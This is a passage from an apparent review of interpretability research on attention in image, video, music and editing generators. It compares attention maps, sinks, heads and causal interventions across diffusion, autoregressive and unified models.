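Infinity is closer to Stable Diffusion. As *Model the Edit, Not the Image* (2026) explains, it predicts all positions within one scale in parallel from the prompt and the coarser scales:

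$$p(z_k \mid Z_{<k},\, c) = \prod_{i} p(z_{k,i} \mid Z_{<k},\, c)$$

Here z_k is the map at scale k and Z_{<k} is the set of maps at all coarser scales. Each scale adds a correction to the enlarged sum of the earlier ones. The prompt enters the model through cross-attention, so DAAM's sum could apply almost unchanged, with scales in place of denoising steps.

*VISTA* (2026) already uses Infinity's cross-attention maps for control. At selected scales, it adjusts the network's inputs until the maps satisfy constraints taken from the prompt, and Infinity then samples that scale's tokens. It doesn't change the weights of the generator or the text encoder. *VISTA* transfers this method directly from U-Nets and relies on the same assumption that the maps show which words influence which regions.

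### Layout without usable word maps

Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Anchor Token Matching*, found that after LlamaGen had generated the last token, its attention from image positions to words contained minimal information about layout. Attention among image tokens was much more informative. When they reduced it to three dimensions, positions with similar content had similar attention patterns, and the objects' shapes became visible. They show this in example pictures but report no overlap scores, so their result can't be compared directly with DAAM's.

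Hu and colleagues also tried copying attention maps from the generation of one image into that of another, as Hertz and colleagues had done in Imagen. This preserved the layout but blurred textures, distorted proportions and made the lighting inconsistent. They attribute these problems to a mismatch between the copied attention and the new sequence. A diffusion model can correct some of the damage in later steps, whereas a badly chosen token in LlamaGen stays in the context for every later token.

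Their own editing method doesn't modify attention. At each position, it samples several candidate tokens under the new prompt and keeps the one closest to the original picture's token. The set of candidates shrinks as generation proceeds, so later tokens can follow the new prompt more closely. The edited picture's attention patterns come to resemble the original's without being copied. The finding that image-to-image attention reflects layout therefore carries over from Stable Diffusion, but the editing technique built on it does not.

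Hu and colleagues also disturbed different parts of the token sequence. Changing the first 20 per cent of tokens shifted structural similarity to the original by 0.56, compared with 0.08 for the last 20 per cent. They conclude that early tokens fix the global structure. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a change to the first fifth can spread to the whole picture, while a change to the last fifth can affect only that fifth. This difference alone could make the early change five times as damaging, and the measured ratio is seven.

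### Heads that respond to the prompt

Word maps may be good in particular heads even if they look poor on average. Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Unified VLMs*, examined individual heads in two unified models, Janus-1.3B and Muddit. Janus-1.3B is an earlier, smaller relative of Janus-Pro. Muddit has an MM-DiT backbone and generates an image by starting with every image token masked and filling in more at each step.

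Both models use classifier-free guidance, so they already run with and without the real prompt. For each head h in layer l, the score is the distance between its activations in the two runs:

$$\delta^{(l,h)} = \left\lVert h_{\text{with prompt}}^{(l,h)} - h_{\text{without}}^{(l,h)} \right\rVert_2$$

Over 500 GenEval prompts, some heads changed a great deal and others hardly at all. The ranking of heads was almost the same from prompt to prompt, with an average rank correlation of 0.970 in Janus and 0.975 in Muddit. In one Janus example, high-scoring heads attended to the region of the chosen word, while low-scoring heads attended diffusely. The corresponding pictures for Muddit instead measure how well a head's change matches the word in value space, so they don't show that its attention behaves the same way.

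A head's score measures the prompt's total influence on it, both direct and indirect. By the middle of the picture, earlier image tokens have taken in information from the prompt, so a head that attends only to those tokens will also differ between the two runs. It can therefore have a high score without attending to the words.

Luo and colleagues then tested whether the ranking was useful. They hypothesised that guidance amplifies noise from the least responsive heads, so they moved those heads' activations part of the way towards their values in the run without the prompt. The table shows FID, where lower is better, for 3,000 prompts about animals.

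| Heads changed | Muddit | Janus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.91 | 27.32 |
| Least responsive to the prompt | 30.41 | 25.95 |
| Same number, chosen by layer alone | 30.71 | 26.55 |
| Same number, at random | 39.31 | 27.12 |
| Most responsive to the prompt | 41.27 | 27.32 |

The choice of heads clearly matters in Muddit, where changing the wrong ones worsens the results. But choosing whole layers works nearly as well as choosing heads, so most of the benefit may come from differences between layers. The team had also tuned the strength of the change for the least responsive heads on the same animal category. The improvement still held across all ten categories and 30,000 prompts, where FID fell from 20.90 to 16.29 in Muddit and from 10.51 to 9.92 in Janus.

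In Janus, the change applies only while the model processes the prompt, before it generates any image tokens. It alters the word vectors that the image tokens later attend to. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the heads that seemed to link words to regions, because those heads do so at the image positions.

A ranking of heads that is stable when a unified model generates images can be unreliable when the same model interprets them. Luo and colleagues had Janus and Muddit describe photographs, and compared each head's response to the real photograph and to a noisy copy. Janus again had a stable ranking, with a correlation of 0.962, but in Muddit the correlation fell from 0.97 at the first step to 0.67 at the last. Strengthening the most responsive heads in Janus raised its accuracy from 85.9 to 86.5 per cent on questions about which objects a photograph contains. The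 same approach did not improve Muddit.

These heads respond to the prompt in general. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, Park and colleagues found heads specific to materials, and weakening them made copper disappear from the image. The results for Janus and Muddit don't show any heads dedicated to materials, animals or colours.

### Attention sinks in FLUX.1, Z-Image and Infinity

The most direct comparison between diffusion and autoregressive models concerns attention sinks. Li and colleagues ran 1,618 prompts from GenEval and DPG-Bench through FLUX.1-dev, Infinity-2B and Z-Image, a diffusion transformer that places image tokens before text tokens. For every head, they averaged the attention each token received over the positions that could attend to it. Otherwise, the first token in a causal sequence would score highly just because every later token can attend to it.

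The table gives the percentage of heads in which a position is the strongest sink, or one of the five strongest.

| Model | Position | Strongest sink | Among the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | 0, first text token | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| FLUX.1 | 7, text | 12.95 | 32.26 |
| FLUX.1 | 511, last text token before the image | 6.05 | 23.06 |
| FLUX.1 | 4544, bottom-left patch | 3.04 | 18.33 |
| Z-Image | 0, first image token | 0.47 | 0.65 |
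| Z-Image | 4096, boundary between image and text | 10.89 | 21.31 |
| Z-Image | 4109, text | 11.62 | 32.49 |
| Infinity | 0, the single token of the coarsest scale | 37.52 | 100.00 |

Like a language model, Infinity favours its first token, which the two diffusion models, FLUX.1 and Z-Image, almost never do. In all three models, only about 3 to 5 per cent of heads are dominated by a sink, but these heads sit at different depths: layers 39 to 47 in FLUX.1, mainly layer 2 in Z-Image and around layers 27 to 30 in Infinity.

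Sinks also move towards image tokens or finer scales as generation proceeds. The share of top sinks in the image rises from 41 to 50 per cent in FLUX.1 and from 7 to 13 per cent in Z-Image. Infinity's score for fine scales rises from 81 to 90 per cent. This rise is harder to interpret, because fine-scale tokens can't attract attention until they are generated late in the run.

The same heads tend to have sinks whatever the prompt, with correlations above 0.98 between the two prompt collections. But the position of the strongest sink varied widely from prompt to prompt in 7 per cent of FLUX.1's heads on GenEval's short prompts, and in 92 per cent on DPG-Bench's longer ones. The figure for Infinity stayed at about 2 per cent. A list of FLUX.1's sink positions made from short prompts may therefore be wrong for long ones.

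Li and colleagues next intervened on the 50 heads with the strongest sinks. The table gives the average percentage change in four scores, two for prompt matching and two for human preference.

| Intervention | FLUX.1 | Z-Image | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage attention to the sinks | −0.19 | −0.36 | −2.79 |
| Set the sinks' value vectors to zero | −0.71 | −0.58 | −5.45 |
| Remove the heads entirely | −4.19 | −2.36 | −6.56 |

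The small losses in the first two rows for FLUX.1 and Z-Image fit Wu and Summa's result for Stable Diffusion 3. Removing whole heads lowers the scores more, but much of that drop would occur whichever heads were removed. In Z-Image, removing the 50 heads with the strongest sinks lowered the scores by 2.36 per cent, compared with 1.84 per cent for 50 random heads and 1.60 per cent for the 50 with the weakest sinks.

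The two models differed most when sink tokens were removed during generation. Removing FLUX.1's three frequent sinks lowered its GenEval score by only about two points, whereas the effect of removing Infinity's first token depended on when it was removed.

| Infinity's first token removed | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 64.6 | 81.8 |
| From the second of 13 scales | 11.4 | 20.3 |
| From the third | 22.8 | 35.7 |
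| From the fourth | 53.8 | 65.5 |
| From the fifth | 62.9 | 73.9 |
| From the ninth | 63.4 | 78.2 |

The sink removed from Infinity is its first token, which is also its first version of the whole picture. When the model generates the second scale, that token is the only part of the image that exists, so removing it cuts the second scale off from everything drawn so far. FLUX.1, by contrast, loses only three tokens out of 4,608. The comparison therefore does not establish that sinks are essential in autoregressive models and dispensable in diffusion models. Li and colleagues treat the scores as a measure of how sensitive each pathway is, and do not attribute the damage to sink behaviour alone. Removing another coarse scale that attracts less attention would help to separate the effect of losing a sink from the effect of losing early image content.

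They also trained one extra token with no content and added it to FLUX.1's image sequence. The GenEval score rose from 67.1 to 68.9, but the new token became the strongest sink in only 0.5 per cent of heads. The old sinks stayed largely in place, so the improvement can't have come from replacing them.

### When can an attribute still change?

In a diffusion model, researchers can ask which denoising steps determine an object or its colour. Huang (2026), in *LOCUS*, asked the equivalent question of Janus-Pro-7B, measuring where along the sequence of 576 image tokens an attribute is still open to change:

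1. Generate pictures from two prompts that differ in one attribute, such as "a red car" and "a blue car".
2. Record the hidden states at every image position in the first run, the donor.
3. Copy the donor's states into the second run over a chosen stretch of the sequence.
4. Check whether the second picture takes on the donor's attribute.

The test resembles the causal tracing that Basu and colleagues used on Stable Diffusion, with positions in the sequence taking the place of layers.

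Huang repeated the experiment in two other autoregressive models. The table shows how much of the sequence, counting from the start, had to come from the donor before half of the pairs switched.

| Attribute | Janus-Pro | LlamaGen-XL | Lumina-mGPT 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 15% | 6% | 33% |
| Number of objects | 8% | 31% | – |
| Size | 28% | 19% | – |
| Colour | 32% | 25% | 50% |
| Presence of an object | 38% | 75% | – |
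| Material | 40% | 50% | – |

Position comes before colour in all three models. The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that structure comes before appearance. The number of objects comes first in Janus-Pro, but that estimate is based on only eight pairs, and its confidence interval runs from 4 to 61 per cent of the sequence. In LlamaGen, number comes after colour, though their intervals overlap. Object presence also seems structural, yet it comes last in LlamaGen and after colour in Janus-Pro.

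Diffusion models also tend to fix composition early and texture later, as Hertz and colleagues saw in Imagen. But the resemblance is only in the order, because an early denoising step covers the whole canvas, while an early token in Janus-Pro represents a patch near the top. If colour appears late in Janus-Pro, that might simply mean the coloured object is lower in the image.

To check this, Huang generated objects at the top, centre and bottom of the picture and copied four rows of tokens at a time. Copying rows 5 to 8 changed the colour in 37 per cent of pairs, and copying rows 9 to 12 changed it in 32 per cent. Copying the last eight rows never changed it, although they should have mattered most if colour depended only on when the model generated its final tokens. The rows whose omission did the most damage also moved down when the object moved from the top to the centre, so the rows that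 support a colour depend at least partly on where the object is.

A comparison of equal-sized bands supports the same conclusion. Moving the copied band from the first quarter of the sequence to the second raised the success rate for colour and size from 29 to 58 per cent, and lowered it for position and number from 62 to 52 per cent. These effects differ by 39 percentage points, but with only 10 to 12 pairs per attribute, the confidence interval is wide, from 1 to 78 points.

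### Does depth matter less than position?

Copying the donor's states along the whole sequence changed the colour at all six layers tested, while copying only the first 64 positions almost never did. Huang concludes that control depends on position in the sequence, not on the layer. In Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1, by contrast, researchers had found that different layers control different attributes.

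These results conflict less than they seem to. Hidden states copied from the donor carry information about the donor's picture, so copying all of them into Janus-Pro is nearly the same as giving it the finished image of the red car. In LlamaGen, where the copied states feed directly into the choice of tokens, copying the full sequence reproduced the donor's picture exactly. Causal tracing in Stable Diffusion had the same weakness, since an activation from the clean run could already contain part of the apple. A fair comparison with LocoGen would leave the image states alone and change the prompt in a few layers.

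Controls show that the copied content matters. Copying states from a pair that differed in size changed the colour in only 5 of 24 cases, compared with 23 of 24 for states from the matching colour pair. The control was weaker for size, where states from the wrong pair changed the judged size in 10 of 22 cases.

Huang also found that information can be hard to use for controlling the output even when it is easy to detect. A simple classifier identified an object's colour among ten options from the image tokens with 67.1 per cent accuracy. Adding the matching colour direction to the first tokens overrode a conflicting prompt in 26.7 per cent of trials, no better than a random direction. Adding it along the whole sequence worked almost every time. The same caution applies to the classifiers that Liu and colleagues trained on Stable Diffusion's attention maps, because detecting information does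 not show that it can be used to control the image.

Huang tested whether knowing an attribute's window helps to repair failed pictures. The method identifies what went wrong, optimises 16 tokens in the corresponding window and generates the picture again. On GenEval++, a set of 280 harder prompts, this raised Janus-Pro's accuracy from 24.6 to 46.8 per cent. The same amount of optimisation raised accuracy to 43.6 per cent when applied at the start of the sequence, 40.7 in a random window and 29.3 in the middle, but lowered it to 23.2 at the end.

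The matched window's 23.6-point lead over the late window is partly expected, because late tokens cannot affect the rows above them. The early window is a better comparison, and there the matched window leads by 3.2 points, with 55 prompts repaired only by the matched window and 46 only by the early one. Position in the sequence matters a great deal, but the evidence that each attribute has its own window is modest.

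Huang suggests the windows arise because Janus-Pro fixes the layout in its early tokens and attends to the word "red" again as it draws each part of the car. The study didn't measure attention, but blocking the link from the car's positions to "red", while leaving it open elsewhere, would test this explanation.

### Models that reason before they draw

Some unified models write out their reasoning before generating an image. During generation, the image can then attend to the user's prompt, the intermediate reasoning, and a refined prompt that summarises what to draw. *UReason* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such models with prompts that require working out what to draw, for instance by following a piece of code or counting apples after several have moved.

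Attention was measured in three of the models. BAGEL and ThinkMorph gave results similar to those of T2I-R1, which generates images autoregressively. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of correct images, and attention is the average weight per text token, multiplied by 10,000.

| | BAGEL | ThinkMorph | T2I-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, user's prompt only | 6.6 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Accuracy, with all the reasoning | 17.8 | 15.4 | 5.2 |
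| Accuracy, refined prompt only | 62.6 | 51.4 | 24.2 |
| Attention to the user's prompt | 1.85 | 1.09 | 1.61 |
| Attention to the intermediate reasoning | 2.56 | 2.06 | 2.53 |
| Attention to the refined prompt | 4.85 | 3.26 | 3.65 |

BAGEL's reasoning was correct 93.4 per cent of the time, so most failures happened when it turned the text into an image. Yang and colleagues suggest that the reasoning competes with the refined prompt for attention. The averages understate this competition. A complete trace is about four times as long as the refined prompt at its end, so the intermediate part is about three times as long as that prompt and, in BAGEL, would receive roughly 1.6 times as much attention in total. However, later texts receive more attention in all three models, and their nearness to the image might account for some of that.

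They also adapted DAAM to BAGEL. One prompt describes a taco for a customer who refused sour cream. BAGEL correctly reasoned that there should be no cream, but drew some anyway. The map for "cream" in the reasoning covered the cream in the picture, and, excluding special tokens, "cream" was among the ten tokens that region attended to most. Similar maps linked "orange" to an unwanted carrot and "sunglasses" to a pair that a driver should have taken off.

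These cases show that DAAM can produce plausible maps in a unified model, but they can't establish that the word caused the object, because once BAGEL has drawn cream for any reason, the word "cream" is a good match for that region. Tang and colleagues' overlapping giraffes and zebras raised the same problem.

An experiment by Yang and colleagues gives firmer evidence about the reasoning as a whole. They kept BAGEL's refined prompt and the format fixed and changed only what came before the prompt.

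| Text before the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Refined prompt alone | 62.6% |
| Original reasoning, then the refined prompt | 21.0% |
| Reasoning from an unrelated task, then the refined prompt | 16.4% |

Length explains little of the drop, since repeating the refined prompt eight times still gave 56.6 per cent. Words that name the thing to leave out, such as "cream", can't be the main problem either, because reasoning about an unrelated task did even more harm.

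Competition for attention is only one possible explanation. The refined prompt comes after the reasoning in the same context, so its word vectors may already contain information from the reasoning before the image attends to them. Removing the reasoning changes those vectors as well as the competition, much as deleting a word from a Stable Diffusion prompt changes the vectors of the words that follow. An experiment could separate these effects by keeping the vectors from the full context and blocking only the image's attention to the reasoning.

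### Which claims have had a test?

| Claim from Stable Diffusion | Evidence in autoregressive and unified models |
|---|---|
| Attention maps control layout | Image-to-image attention reflects layout in LlamaGen, but copying maps damages the picture |
| A word's map marks its object | Examples only: poor in LlamaGen, good in selected Janus heads, plausible in BAGEL |
| Overlapping maps go with missing objects | Not tested |
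| Adjectives spread beyond their nouns | Not tested |
| Particular heads serve particular concepts | Heads differ in their response to the whole prompt; single concepts not tested |
| Averaging relevant heads improves maps | Not tested |
| A small share of what heads write carries a concept | Not tested |
| Removing a word shifts attention in specific heads | Tested only by replacing the whole prompt |
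| A few layers control styles, objects or facts | Not tested by changing the prompt in selected layers |

Several of the missing tests should be easier in Janus-Pro or LlamaGen than in FLUX.1. Because the image never alters the word vectors, researchers could compute a key for "copper" at any layer without adding the word to the prompt. They would have to account for the word's position in the sequence, but Park and colleagues' method of scoring heads could otherwise still be used. A prompt swap would also be simpler, because replacing the stored text keys and values in one layer would leave those in the other layers unchanged, which is not guaranteed in FLUX.1.

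## Do the findings extend to video and to editing from a reference image?

A video generator has to place each object in every frame, so a word's attention map becomes a sequence of maps. A noun usually names something visible in each frame, but a verb such as "kick" names a change between frames, so it isn't obvious which patches its map should cover. Editing from a reference image raises a different problem, because the colour of a chair may come from that image rather than from any word in the prompt.

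### Similar patterns, different layers

Video diffusion transformers treat a clip as one long sequence of patches from all its frames. They take in text in the same two ways as image models. Wan2.1 has separate cross-attention layers, like PixArt-α, while CogVideoX, HunyuanVideo and Mochi use joint attention, like FLUX.1.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Attention in Video Diffusion Transformers*, found much the same striped attention pattern across models and prompts, with patches attending mostly to their neighbours and to nearby frames. *Parameterized Stripe Attention for Efficient Video Generation* (2026) describes matching patterns in CogVideoX, HunyuanVideo and Wan2.1, and attributes the similarity to shared features of their designs and training objectives. These patterns describe how patches attend to one another, so two models could share them and still use the prompt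 quite differently.

To see what the patterns control, Wen and colleagues copied self-attention maps from one Wan2.1 run into another. When the source video showed a driving car and the new prompt asked for a running dog, the result kept the structure of the car video and ignored the new prompt. When the new prompt only added "red", the car turned red and almost nothing else changed. Turning the car into a truck worked poorly. In Stable Diffusion, copying self-attention in every layer similarly preserved the structure but blocked the edit. When the team copied one Wan2.1 layer at a time, only layer 3 made the video closely resemble the source. The evidence consists of example videos, without scores.

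Some layers affect video quality far more than their attention maps suggest. Most of Mochi's attention weights look negligible, yet masking the smallest 10 per cent visibly degraded the video. Wen and colleagues traced the damage to layers 44 and 45, whose maps look like those of other layers. Quality remained reasonable when they left these two layers intact and masked 70 per cent of the weights in the others.

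They then took a variant of Mochi with the same weakness, reset its last four blocks to random weights and retrained them, keeping the rest of the model frozen. Masking 20 per cent of the weights in those blocks no longer did any harm. Because the architecture was unchanged, the sensitivity must have come from the original training. This bears on the question left open by the comparison of Stable Diffusion with OpenJourney, although it doesn't show whether layers that control styles or objects would also move after retraining.

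Attention sinks, which the retraining also removed, vary between models. Wen and colleagues saw them consistently in Mochi, occasionally in HunyuanVideo, and not in Wan or CogVideoX. Mochi's sinks are video patches, mostly in the first latent frame, with unusually short value vectors. Switching off all the heads with sinks, about 4 per cent of the total, preserved the quality of the example video, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads harmed it. Sinks in FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 also seemed dispensable.

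Mochi and HunyuanVideo concentrate their attention to text on the marker that starts the prompt, and this token strongly affects Mochi's output. When Wen and colleagues removed the features of every later text token, Mochi still generated a very similar video of a flower opening in a meadow. The text encoder reads in both directions, so the start marker can summarise the whole prompt. An attention map for the word "flower" could therefore miss most of the prompt's influence on the video.

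### Nouns: the map can follow an object without moving it

In the video model Wan2.1, attention maps for nouns look much as they do in Stable Diffusion. *Attention of a Kiss* (Cole and Grierson, 2025) explored four prompts with two seeds each. The map for "car" followed the car across the frame, and the map for "Eiffel Tower" marked the tower. The maps for "cat" and "ball" often each covered both objects when the cat was playing with the ball. The map for "kiss" gathered around the lips and faces but was less precise, and the map for "romantic" spread across the scene.

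The attention maps for nouns also form early. Cole and Grierson could make out the composition in them at step 2 of 15, when the video itself still looked like noise. *Emergent Temporal Correspondences from Video Diffusion Transformers* (2025) similarly shows the map for "shark" going from coarse to fine.

In an example from *MotionGrounder* (2026), the attention maps for "fox" and "raccoon" overlapped and the model drew one fused animal. With an added loss that aligns objects with their captions, the maps separated and both animals appeared. Tang and colleagues found a similar failure in Stable Diffusion, but showed only that overlapping maps correlated with missing objects. The *MotionGrounder* example is slightly stronger evidence that overlap causes the failure because it involves an intervention, but the loss may have helped in ways other than separating the maps.

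In *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested head by head whether a good noun map identifies a cause. Their main example was a video of a basketball falling and bouncing, generated by the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1. At step 3 of 50, the average map for "basketball" showed several candidate positions in a frame. By about step 5 it showed only one, and by step 7 the ball's path was clear.

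They gave each cross-attention head two scores. One measured how much of its attention to "basketball" fell on the final path during the first ten steps, and the other estimated how much the head changed the model's prediction there. They then switched off groups of heads and watched the resulting videos.

| Heads switched off | Effect on the ball |
|---|---|
| No clear path in the map, outside the first two layers | Some change in size, same motion |
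| Clear path, large contribution | The trajectory collapses |
| Clear path, small contribution | Slight shift at the start, same trajectory |

The heads in the last row had maps that followed the ball, but the ball took the same path without them, so a map that follows the motion is not evidence enough that its head causes it. Li and colleagues explain that other heads write information about the motion into the video patches, and the maps of the less important heads then reflect it. The classification held for most of the other prompts and seeds they tried.

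### Verbs: finding the region takes more work

In *I'm a Map! Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps*, Jun, Kang and colleagues (2026) looked for the regions that correspond to words such as "walking". They found raw attention maps unreliable, although the brightest patch was usually in the right place. For objects, it fell on the target 95 per cent of the time. ConceptAttention had the further problem that its concepts compete, so a moving leg cannot be fully assigned to both "leg" and "walking".

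Their method, IMAP, starts from the brightest patch:

1. In each frame, find the patch whose query best matches the word's key.
2. Compare that patch's attention output with those of the other patches, so that similar patches light up.
3. For a verb, use only the heads whose outputs differ most between frames.

They tested it on 504 clips filmed with a static camera, using one motion word per clip and 150 different words in all. The table gives the average of five scores, including localisation in space and time, and higher is better. The figures come from the supplement to *I'm a Map! Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps* and are for each method's better variant.

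| Method | HunyuanVideo | CogVideoX-2B | CogVideoX-5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| ConceptAttention | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| IMAP | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

ConceptAttention clearly beat raw attention at finding objects in photographs, but it has almost no advantage here except in the largest CogVideoX. The choice of layers matters again. In CogVideoX-5B, IMAP scored 0.47 with all 42 layers and 0.65 with only seven.

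In video, attention maps seem harder to extract for verbs than for nouns, though the verb scores and the 95 per cent for objects measure different things. People rated Stable Diffusion's verb maps about as highly as its noun maps, but a still image only has to show a pose, not movement.

An IMAP map is also further from a causal explanation than a raw attention map, because it highlights patches that resemble the patch best matching "walking", regardless of what caused the resemblance. Jun and colleagues discard the early denoising steps because their maps are noisy. If motion forms as early in CogVideoX as in Wan2.1, where the ball's path formed in the first five steps, IMAP mostly locates a motion after the model has determined it.

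### Heads for space and heads for time

Jung, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads*, studied attention between patches, mainly in CogVideoX. They sorted heads by attention pattern. Spatial heads attend within a frame, while temporal heads link patches across frames. To extract motion from a head, they matched each patch to the one it attended to most in another frame and recorded how far apart the two were. The motion maps from temporal heads matched optical flow, a standard estimate of how pixels move, better than those from spatial heads.

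They next used these maps to transfer the motion of a reference video to a new one, adjusting the new video's latent until its motion map matched. Temporal heads gave a motion fidelity score of 66.2, compared with 63.1 for all heads and 53.6 for spatial heads. Optimising the latent during 10 denoising steps instead of 12 lowered the score to 50.1, and optimising it during 15 lowered the score to 56.0. Spatial heads clearly did worse, but the advantage of temporal heads over all heads is small for a method this sensitive to the number of steps.

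The transfer test shows that temporal heads contain a good record of motion. It is weaker evidence that the heads create the motion, because the adjustment acts on the whole latent. Jung and colleagues also perturbed the temporal heads to guide generation, which raised a measure of motion by 15 per cent on 100 videos. But image quality also rose by 14 per cent, so the effect was not specific to motion.

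### Where is a motion encoded?

In *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models*, Liu and Zhang (2026) compared two places where Wan2.1 might encode a motion: the attention to the prompt and the code for each frame's position in time. They zeroed the encoded vectors for a verb in all 30 cross-attention layers and measured the motion with X-CLIP, a model that matches videos with text. The table shows how far each motion's score fell.

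| | push | bite | kick | headbutt | slap | punch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in motion score | 1.53 | 1.07 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.42 | −0.10 |

The verb's own token matters for most of these motions, but the punching motion still appeared after the token for "punch" was removed. The text encoder may have spread the meaning of "punch" to neighbouring words, as encoders did in image models. With at most a few prompts per motion, chance could also explain some of the differences between verbs.

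Wan2.1 encodes position with rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate queries and keys according to each patch's position in space and time. Liu and Zhang reduced the temporal rotations to zero, giving all frames the same temporal position. The videos became almost static, losing camera movement as well as the requested action. Text attention thus helps specify which motion appears, while temporal position supports movement in general. Liu and Zhang judged the RoPE videos only by eye, so the two effects cannot be compared on a common scale.

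Spatial position codes also affect motion in video. Li and colleagues found that these codes make patches attend more to the same place in other frames, which can leave a ball hanging in mid-air if its position in one frame is wrong early in denoising. Weakening the codes during the first five denoising steps, without retraining, raised Wan2.1's physical plausibility score from 29.5 to 39.9 per cent on 343 prompts.

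Liu and Zhang also built a tool for removing motions, called MUTE. At each step, it runs the model with the verb's vector and again with a neutral one:

$$d_t = v(x_t, c_{\text{verb}}) - v(x_t, c_{\text{neutral}})$$

Here v is the model's prediction at step t, x_t the noisy video, c_verb the encoded prompt and c_neutral the same prompt with the verb neutralised. MUTE subtracts a multiple of d_t, mainly where d_t is largest. For "kicking", d_t was largest around the body and the things it touched. Both predictions start from the same noisy video, so comparing them avoids the drift that makes the effect of deleting a word from a prompt hard to interpret. A map of d_t shows where the verb changes the prediction, whereas an attention map gives only indirect evidence of this.

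In Wan2.1, MUTE lowered the motion score by an average of 1.24 across 20 motions. In a test on five motions, it lowered the score by 1.84, but subtracting a random direction of the same size still lowered it by 1.19. Much of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the video in any way. In CogVideoX-2B, the average score fell by only 0.29, and it rose for six of the 20 motions. Liu and Zhang suggest that joint attention makes the effect of a word more diffuse. The models also differ in their text encoders and position codes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of joint attention.

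### Music models use the same layers for many concepts

Music also unfolds in time, and here researchers have repeated the prompt-swapping test from image models. Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026), in *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, replaced the text keys and values in one cross-attention layer at a time, for example switching "violin" to "trumpet". They scored each layer by the share of the full effect that it produced alone:

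$$I(l) = \frac{s_l - s_{\text{none}}}{s_{\text{all}} - s_{\text{none}}}$$

where s measures how well the music matches the new concept after swapping layer l, no layers or all layers. With up to 256 prompt pairs per concept and eight seeds each, the same small groups of layers controlled vocals, tempo, mood, instruments and genre.

| Model | Denoiser | Layers above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AudioLDM2 | U-Net | 45–51 of 64 |
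| Stable Audio Open | Diffusion transformer | 12–14 |
| Ace-Step | Transformer trained by flow matching | 7 and 8 of 24 |

As in image models, a few layers therefore control the output of music models, in both U-Nets and transformers. In music, the same layers handle very different concepts, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.5 had separate layers for styles and objects. However, the threshold was only 0.10, and the team applied it after averaging over concepts, which favours layers that several concepts share.

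### When the prompt shares its tokens with a reference picture

According to *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, U-Nets usually take in a reference image through extra modules. In FLUX.1 Kontext, where the reference image shares a sequence with the text, the output can get a colour directly from the reference or indirectly through text tokens that have taken in colour information from it.

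Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, separated these routes in FLUX.2 Klein 9B. They assembled 2,875 editing tasks whose instructions never named the property to be copied, such as "draw a chair in this colour" with a plain red reference picture. They took the text vectors from the middle of an edit and fed them to a new run with an empty prompt and no reference. The reference's colour appeared in all the new pictures and its style in 92 per cent, but a person's identity never did.

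That shows what the text vectors contain. To find out what the model uses, Ge and colleagues blocked either the text tokens or the output patches from attending to the reference in every layer. In a separate test, they copied text vectors from one edit into another that had the same instruction but a different reference. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the pictures.

| Intervention | Outcome | Colour | Style | Identity |
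|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text cannot attend to the reference | Property lost | 86.2% | 97.3% | 45.6% |
| Output cannot attend to the reference | Property lost | 13.4% | 16.4% | 76.7% |
| Copy all text vectors | Property carried over | 92.0% | 87.6% | 0.7% |
| Copy padding vectors only | Property carried over | 85.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| Copy the instruction's vectors only | Property carried over | 0.4% | 2.9% | 0.4% |

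Colour and style travel mainly from the reference into the text tokens and from there to the output. Ge and colleagues support this order with a further experiment, in which they blocked the direct route from reference to output throughout the network and cut off the reference completely partway through. Style still reached the output if the cut came after the eighth double-stream block, and colour did if it came after the tenth single-stream block. Each was lost if the cut came earlier.

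Identity information mostly passes directly between image tokens. Yet blocking the text route destroyed identity in 45.6 per cent of cases, which is hard to reconcile with Ge and colleagues' description of that route as barely affecting identity. Text tokens may help to preserve a face even though they can't transfer it to another picture by themselves. The colour and style results are not perfect either, and the researchers expect that the model has backup routes.

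The padding result changes how to read a text token's map. In the chair example, the red travels through padding tokens, which stand for no word. A padding token's map might highlight the red chair, while the maps for the words of the instruction don't show where the colour came from. *Padding Tone* had already found that padding in FLUX.1 gains visual content inside the denoiser. In FLUX.2, some of that content is now known to come from the reference image.

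The vectors for the words in the instruction carried almost none of the reference's colour or style into another edit, so the attention map for "chair" may still concern the chair. But this depends on the model. Qwen-Image-Edit's text encoder takes the reference picture as input along with the instruction, so even before the first denoising block, a token's vector can contain information that its word doesn't express.

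## What evidence would make a claim about several architectures credible?

Attention heads within a layer can do different jobs, and the same job can be done by heads in different layers. Anyone who claims that Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1 share a mechanism therefore has to say what is supposed to match.

### Five ways to be the same

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five kinds of match between language models. Each has a counterpart in image generation.

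| Kind of match | What would be the same | Example from image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job a component does | In both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, weakening the heads most relevant to a concept removes it from the picture |
| Positional | The component's absolute or relative depth | The layers that control written words are nearly four fifths of the way through SDXL and DeepFloyd IF, but before the middle of Stable Diffusion 3 |
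| Developmental | When the component appears in training | Noun maps might become accurate after each model has trained on about the same number of pictures |
| Relational | How the component connects to others | One head marks where an object belongs, and a later head uses the mark to place the shape |
| Configurational | The geometry of the weights or activations | The components for Van Gogh and Monet might partly overlap in every model, as they do in Stable Diffusion 2.1 |

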